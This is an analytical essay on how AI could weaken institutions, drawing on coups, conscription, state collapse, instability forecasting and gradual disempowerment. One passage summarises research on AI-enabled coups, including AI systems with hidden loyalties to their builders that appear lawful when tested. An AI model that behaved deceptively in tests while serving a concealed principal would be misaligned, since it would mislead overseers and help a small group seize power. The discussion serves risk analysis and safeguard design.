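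Sharon Nepstad compared how the armed forces of three Arab countries responded to the uprisings of 2011. Egypt's army declined to save the president. Bahrain's forces, which the Sunni monarchy had filled with Sunnis and foreigners, stayed loyal against mostly Shia protesters. In Syria many soldiers deserted, but most senior officers came from the president's religious minority and stood by him. Nepstad also found that soldiers considered whether the government was likely to survive, much as the officials Solnick studied did. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that rulers can reduce the risk that soldiers will refuse orders by choosing ones who have little in common with the public. Replacing soldiers with machines would take this strategy further.

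### Mass armies and the vote

Soldiers may also have gained political rights because rulers needed them. Kulveit and colleagues apply Tilly's argument about responsive states to military service as well as taxes. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni similarly argue that rulers who adopted conscription provided more public services and took less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017).

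If so, the bargain depended on technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, examined 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would soon have starved, because armies got most of their food from the land they crossed. After 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, great powers at war had armies about 2 million men larger on average. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.6% in the 1700s. After 1970 it fell back to roughly its level before 1859. The researchers attribute this fall partly to missiles and other precise long-range weapons.

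Onorato and colleagues studied army size rather than voting rights, but they also recorded when each country made conscription universal, with no exemption for property owners and no right to buy a substitute. The table compares these dates with the year when nearly all men gained a lasting right to vote in national elections.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
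| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905, and briefly in 1793–94 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | By the 1850s, for white men |

Only Britain and Italy fit the theory closely. French and white American men could vote long before universal conscription, while German, Austrian, Japanese and Russian men got the vote 39 to 58 years after it. More than a million Indian soldiers served Britain overseas in the First World War, but very few Indians could vote afterwards. Military service was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning the vote, but it gave people a good argument for it, as in 1971, when the United States lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War.

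Voting rights have also outlasted mass armies. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither restricted the vote afterward. Many more countries became democratic over the following decades. This counts against the idea that rights disappear soon after rulers stop needing soldiers. However, these governments still needed people for nearly everything else, including their smaller armies.

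### What AI would change

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. A government cannot do too much harm to the people its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both limits, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. The researchers also expect automation to appeal to rulers because AI officials, if properly controlled, would not take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience.

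The researcher Ben Garfinkel asked in 2021 whether democracy might be temporary. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and democracy became common only in the past two centuries. Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from voters, who had less reason to demand that the state confiscate factories because these are harder to divide up than landed estates. It also gave elites more to fear from revolt, because workers who lived close together in cities and served in mass armies could threaten them.

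Automation could reverse both changes. Revolts would be easier to suppress, as Drago and Laine fear, and rulers would no longer need conscripts. Elites would also have more to fear from elections if most people lived on state payments and voted for larger ones. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. Von Knebel (2026) likewise argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last.

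Garfinkel accepts that such theories are hard to confirm. His theory explains why elites gave people the vote better than it explains how they would take it back. In an established democracy, someone would have to abolish or rig elections while voters, courts and officials could still resist. The danger therefore depends partly on whether a government automates its security forces before anyone tries to stop it.

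Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, concentrate on that period. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power, even in an established democracy:

1. A head of state or commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey one person, and so no longer need human supporters.
2. AI systems could have hidden loyalties to whoever built them, and appear lawful in tests.
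3. A few executives or officials could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

Davidson and colleagues say that all three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. Their argument is about opportunity, and leaders who would never have planned a coup might attempt one if it became easy.

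### Harder to break, easier to capture

In the Soviet "bank run" Solnick describes, officials stole because they had careers and families to look after and could see others getting away with it. Software has no such reason to steal or desert. A ministry staffed largely by AI could keep collecting taxes and paying pensions through a crisis in which human staff would have left, so automation should make it less likely that a state collapses as the Soviet Union did, because its officials stop obeying.

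Capture would become easier for the same reason. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, it rises to 81%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but the example still shows that a ruler gains a lot even before replacing every commander.

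The protection against collapse also has limits. The Soviet officials who took the most valuable assets were managers, who may be the last people a government replaces. A few managers running an automated ministry could steal more than before, with fewer colleagues to notice. Copies of one AI system might also share a fault that could disable every army unit at once, whereas Xu's refusal in 1989 did not stop the rest of the Chinese army.

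Rulers can remove disobedient staff without AI. Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees after a failed coup in 2016. Such purges usually deprive a state of experience it needs, which gives rulers a reason to limit them. AI that could do the dismissed employees' work would make up for much of that loss.

### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts check these systems for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. They also recommend sharing access to the most capable systems among several independent bodies, and avoiding a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

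A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders could protect people better than soldiers have, since soldiers have often obeyed orders to kill civilians. But it would have to identify which orders were unlawful, and that can be unclear at the time. A federal judge did not rule the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor illegal until weeks after it happened, and in many coups both sides claim legal authority. When the law is in dispute, the machine should probably pause and involve several human authorities, although delay could be dangerous during a foreign attack.

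A powerful leader could also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but argue that one person could not easily remove safeguards that a legislature or an outside supplier controls. Dividing control among rival bodies therefore looks more robust than relying only on a rule in the software, because whoever controls the software could change the rule.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They consider such limits a stopgap without international agreement, because states compete. The overseers would also need to be able to refuse without losing their jobs.

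### How much governments still depend on people

Governments still need large numbers of staff. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and China about 2 million. Across OECD countries, nearly one worker in five has a government job. Better chatbots could not replace all of these people, because much of the work of soldiers, police officers and nurses is physical.

The war in Ukraine shows that a government can automate many of its weapons and still depend on soldiers. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties at the front, according to Ukrainian and Western officials. Both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers to hold ground and to fly and supply the drones. A drone pilot can refuse an order just as a rifleman can, although a pilot far from the target may find it easier to obey.

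Total staff numbers could be misleading, however. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A government could employ millions of teachers and clerks and still have automated the few units that guard the capital. A better measure would be how many people must cooperate before a government can arrest an opponent, shut down a broadcaster or use force against a crowd, and whether that number is falling.

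## Whether weakened institutions lead to general collapse

When one institution fails, another can often repair some of the damage. Court cases ended Robodebt, Parliament reformed Chancery, and the governments of the republics took over when the Soviet state dissolved. In a general collapse, the institutions that could make these repairs would be failing too. Several authors think AI could cause such a collapse by weakening many institutions at once.

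### Tainter's theory of complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, laws, specialists and soldiers, which people support through taxes or labour. The first additions bring large benefits because societies tend to start with effective solutions that need few resources. Later additions need at least as many resources and achieve less. Eventually upkeep leaves few reserves for a drought or an invasion, and many people would be better off without the apparatus they maintain. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of complexity.

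To see why a shock can have this effect, suppose a state has four layers of administration, each costing 10 a year.

| Layer | Yearly benefit | Gain after cost | Gain if a shock halves the benefit | Gain if AI then halves the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | +40 | +15 | +20 |
| Second | 30 | +20 | +5 | +10 |
| Third | 15 | +5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Fourth | 12 | +2 | −4 | +1 |

Before the shock, every layer is worth keeping, although the last two add little. After it, people would be better off with only two.

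Tainter's main example was Rome. Conquest was so profitable at first that in 167 BC the Romans stopped taxing their citizens' land. Later emperors had few rich neighbours left to plunder but still had to pay the army. By the late 260s AD they had cut the silver content of their main coin from nearly 100% to less than 5%, and heavy taxes later drove some farmers off their land. Tainter argued that many people in the western provinces lost little when Germanic kings replaced the emperor.

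Complexity is hard to measure, so the theory could be made to fit any collapse after the event. The eastern half of the Roman Empire was complex too, yet it outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years. Tainter argued that it survived partly because it drastically simplified its army and administration in the seventh century. If he was right, a state can sometimes deliberately cut its costs before it collapses.

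He also thought that a modern state could not collapse alone, because rivals would absorb it or prop it up, and that the next collapse would therefore be global. Somalia's central government nevertheless collapsed in 1991, and no neighbour took the country over.

### Does AI make complexity cheaper?

In the table's last column, AI halves the cost of administration and all four layers are worth keeping again. An agency could make a similar saving by using AI to check returns, summarise files and find contradictions between rules. That would postpone the point at which upkeep costs more than it brings in.

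How much work AI saves an institution also depends on how much work other people create for it. If an agency's software reads filings twice as fast but applicants send filings twice as long, the agency saves no time. Services flooded with AI-written requests already face this problem. Lawyers can use the same tools, and Shah and Levy found more docket entries per case in American federal courts even where both sides had lawyers. Businesses can also use AI to find ways around a rule, and officials can use it to draft further rules in response. Tax software may be a precedent, since it spares Americans most of the arithmetic and so reduces the pressure on Congress to simplify the tax code.

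AI therefore seems most likely to reduce the cost of complexity where an agency controls how much work there is, as when it calculates a pension from records it already holds. In lawsuits and tax avoidance, each side has a reason to match the other's effort, so both may do more work for the same result.

### The Late Bronze Age

The best-known case of linked failure comes from the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC. Egypt, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and trading cities such as Ugarit in Syria exchanged metals, grain and diplomatic letters. They made tools and weapons with copper, much of it from Cyprus, and tin, some of which probably came from Central Asia. Within a few decades, attackers had destroyed Ugarit, the Hittite capital was empty, and the Greek palaces had burned, after which Greeks stopped writing for about 400 years.

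The archaeologist Eric Cline named his account *1177 B.C.* (2014) after the year when, by his dating, Egypt fought off invaders now known as the Sea Peoples. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) treats 1177 as a rough date for a process that took decades. Cline argues that no single disaster would have been enough to cause the collapse. Drought, famine, earthquakes, invaders and perhaps rebellions came close together and disrupted the trade the palaces relied on.

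The evidence for drought is fairly good. Tree rings from central Turkey indicate three exceptionally dry years from 1198 to 1196 BC, and surviving letters contain urgent Hittite requests for grain. The order of events is much less certain. Archaeologists can rarely date a burned palace to within a decade, so they cannot tell whether its destruction was a cause or a result of the collapse in trade. They also disagree about where the Sea Peoples came from, and whether these invaders caused the crisis or were fleeing from it.

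Trade links spread help as well as harm, since Egypt had sent grain to the Hittites during an earlier shortage. Cline's *After 1177 B.C.* (2024) describes how Egypt survived in a weaker form, Assyria recovered, and Phoenician cities such as Tyre prospered and spread the alphabet that Greeks later adapted. Even here, some societies survived and took over some of the others' roles.

A few AI models might be a modern equivalent of tin if courts, banks and ministries all depended on them. A fault in one model could then disrupt all these institutions at once. But organisations can keep a second software supplier ready far more easily than a Bronze Age king could find another source of tin.

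### Collapse or adaptation

Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee think people use the word "collapse" too readily. Their collection *Questioning Collapse* (2010) responds to Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), which treats the Maya and Easter Island as warnings about environmental damage. Many Maya cities in the southern lowlands lost their kings and most of their inhabitants in the 800s and 900s. But people moved, cities further north grew, and millions of Maya live in Mexico and Central America today. Contributors to *Questioning Collapse* blame much of Easter Island's population decline on European diseases and slave raids.

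*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* similarly argues that apparent collapses in the archaeological record may often be social transformations. It suggests that people maintain an established order partly because they have invested so much in it, and that distrust can then spread from person to person. This spread of distrust resembles the loss of confidence among Soviet officials.

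As the critics argue, a people can outlive its rulers, but its institutions may not survive. Maya society adapted, but kingship in the southern cities stopped performing its function, so it collapsed. The critique weakens the claim that nobody can rebuild after such a loss, though rebuilding can take generations. Most ancient people were farmers who could feed themselves without a palace, whereas a modern city would soon run short of food if electricity, payments and transport all failed.

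### How long states last

Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied the lifespans of 324 premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The website Resilience reports similar results from a second database of 291 societies. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires had found that an empire's age did not affect its risk of ending, but Kemp considers that study's data too limited.

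The researchers suggest that environmental damage and growing inequality could make older states more fragile. The levelling-off after two centuries may occur because the most fragile states have ended by then, leaving a sturdier group, so it does not necessarily mean that states stop weakening.

Kemp, who compiled the main database, explains that a state's ending can be a complete breakdown, a change of political form or merely a new ruling dynasty. Rome's change from republic to empire counts, although the Roman state later grew stronger. The study therefore measures political turnover as well as collapse. Its states all formed before 1800, so it cannot show how an industrial state ages or whether AI would speed up that aging.

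*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) presents a model in which a state can become fragile without looking weak. Factions choose between accepting the political order and starting a costly rebellion. Mild dissatisfaction does little harm at first, but once political inequality has built up, it can trigger a sudden collapse. In the model, the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test the model against, so they checked only how sensitive its results were to their assumptions.

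### Forecasting political instability

Researchers have enough data on recent decades to forecast political crises. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) studied civil wars, genocides and sudden adverse regime changes between 1955 and 2003. It compared 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 cases in which a country in the same region was stable at the time. Four conditions two years earlier were enough to distinguish most of the unstable countries from the stable ones.

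| Condition two years earlier | Odds of instability |
|---|---|
| Partial democracy with polarised factions, compared with a full autocracy | 37 times as high |
| Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries | 22 times as high |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile, compared with the 25th) | 7 times as high |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | 2 times as high |

These estimates are imprecise. The figure for factional partial democracies, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 101. Full democracies were not clearly riskier than full autocracies.

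The model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases, which is impressive for four variables. But most of its warnings would be false alarms because outbreaks are rare. They began in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year). Across 1,000 country-years, a model with the same accuracy would flag about 15 of the 19 that led to instability and nearly 180 that did not, so only about one warning in 13 would be right.

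The model has also become less accurate. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it on new data. It did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

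The model contains no measure of technology. It also compares countries in the same year, so it would miss any effect that AI had on all of them at once. At most, the results are a reason to watch whether AI helps turn a stable democracy into a partial one with bitterly opposed factions, the most dangerous category in the model.

### When harms reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. They point out that the connections that let these systems check each other, as when governments regulate companies, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes. Using one system to correct another can also move the problem from one to the other. A government that controlled AI-made media to protect the public would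 gain power over what voters hear, which might make it harder for them to hold that government to account.

Tobacco also shows that correction can work. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, but about 11% did by the early 2020s, after decades of research, lawsuits, taxes and bans. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the scientists, lawyers and voters who achieved this had influence because companies and governments still needed people.

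Institutions can weaken one another without collapsing, because each loss may cause a smaller one. If a loss of 10 in one institution causes a loss of 3 elsewhere, which causes another of 0.9, and so on, the total settles at about 14. If each loss caused another 80% as large, the total would reach 50. The total would grow without limit only if each loss caused another at least as large. Nobody has measured the ratio of each loss to the one before it in real institutions, and it could change as AI spreads.

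*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads through connected parts, grows through feedback and may push the whole system past a threshold.

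Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 in which fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to others to locate the thresholds beyond which a society would collapse. Until those are known, nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or in temporary difficulty.

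*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several harms, these harms will do much more damage together than separately, and the result could be a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Turchin makes an assumption similar to the second claim when he multiplies the parts of his stress index.

For the second claim, Bales describes four ways AI could reduce a society's ability to respond to problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up the money and staff needed for other problems. Rich people could protect themselves from the harm and so have little reason to stop it. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

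Bales aims to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies ways a mission might fail. The paper therefore concentrates on bad outcomes, though Bales accepts that harms can also offset each other. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, for instance, and AI could strengthen governments. Bales also assumes that people can keep up with the pace of change, at least with the help of AI tools.

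Bales cites the pandemic as an example of exhausted capacity, because it left British hospitals and officials with little to spare. The pandemic also tested whether linked institutions would fail together. It disrupted hospitals, schools, courts and trade in nearly every country within months, but rich countries did not suffer a general collapse. That is some evidence of resilience, although the worst of the pandemic passed within a few years, whereas pressure from AI may keep growing.

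### A simulation of lost capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to show how institutions might lose the ability to recover. Officials respond to whatever crisis attracts most attention and neglect prevention. They then delegate more decisions to AI because human judgement seems slow, and people lose the ability to challenge its recommendations. Sahoo represents this with an equation:

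capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ × share of decisions delegated − α if people's judgement goes unused)

Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8%, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9%. In the simulation, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall too low to recover. Slower rates extend this to 40–50 years and faster ones shorten it to 8–12. Capacity always falls this low, which Sahoo treats as evidence that the result is robust.

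But the equation guarantees that outcome, because nothing in it can increase capacity. If people keep delegating a fixed share of decisions, capacity shrinks towards zero whatever the rates are. The table assumes that AI makes every decision and people's judgement goes unused. It compares Sahoo's equation with a version in which institutions rebuild 10% of their missing capacity each year, a figure that is invented, like the rest of the example.

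| Sahoo's scenario | Yearly loss | Years until 10% of capacity is left | Long-run capacity with rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | 45 | 67% |
| Baseline | 17% | 12 | 37% |
| Fast | 30% | 6 | 25% |

When the equation includes rebuilding, capacity falls a long way but never disappears. The published equation therefore predicts irreversible loss because it omits recovery, and the assumed rates determine only when that loss happens. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

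The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo claims that complex mental skills fade by 10–20% a month, but the one paper cited for this is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As historical support, Sahoo reports that American spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because the government spent trillions of dollars in both years. Even correct figures would show only that budgets changed before AI governed anything.

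The equation also has only one measure of capacity, so it does not test whether losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce each other. The worry is still reasonable, since agencies under pressure do neglect prevention. Sahoo suggests useful ways to look for the problem, such as tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in prevention jobs.

### AI as normal technology

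Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that institutions will have time to adjust. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI models from the development of useful products, and from the changes organisations must make to benefit from those products. A hospital that buys a new system has to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy as well. They are still concerned about inequality, loss of trust and damage to the press, and want governments to make institutions more resilient.

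AI models are improving very fast. METR measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-related tasks, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. In October 2025, the best agent met professional standards on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% about a year later.

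The wider economy has changed much less, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour grew at close to its average rate since 1947, and unemployment stayed low. In the European Union, four in five firms with at least ten employees did not use AI in 2025, although adoption had grown rapidly.

Individuals have adopted AI far faster than organisations have. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, less than three years after its release. Many users rely on AI for only a small part of their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but someone who wants to sue an agency may need it for only one afternoon. A court cannot put off receiving AI-written claims the way a factory owner could put off installing electric motors. Many flooded services have yet to respond.

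Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for harms that arise when institutions adopt AI themselves, such as automated decisions and skill erosion. A ministry can pause its own project, but it has much less control over what citizens, companies and foreign governments do with the same tools.

Organisations could also begin to adopt AI faster, because AI agents can already rewrite much of an organisation's software, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. Agents do far less to shorten union negotiations, budget votes or court cases over liability.
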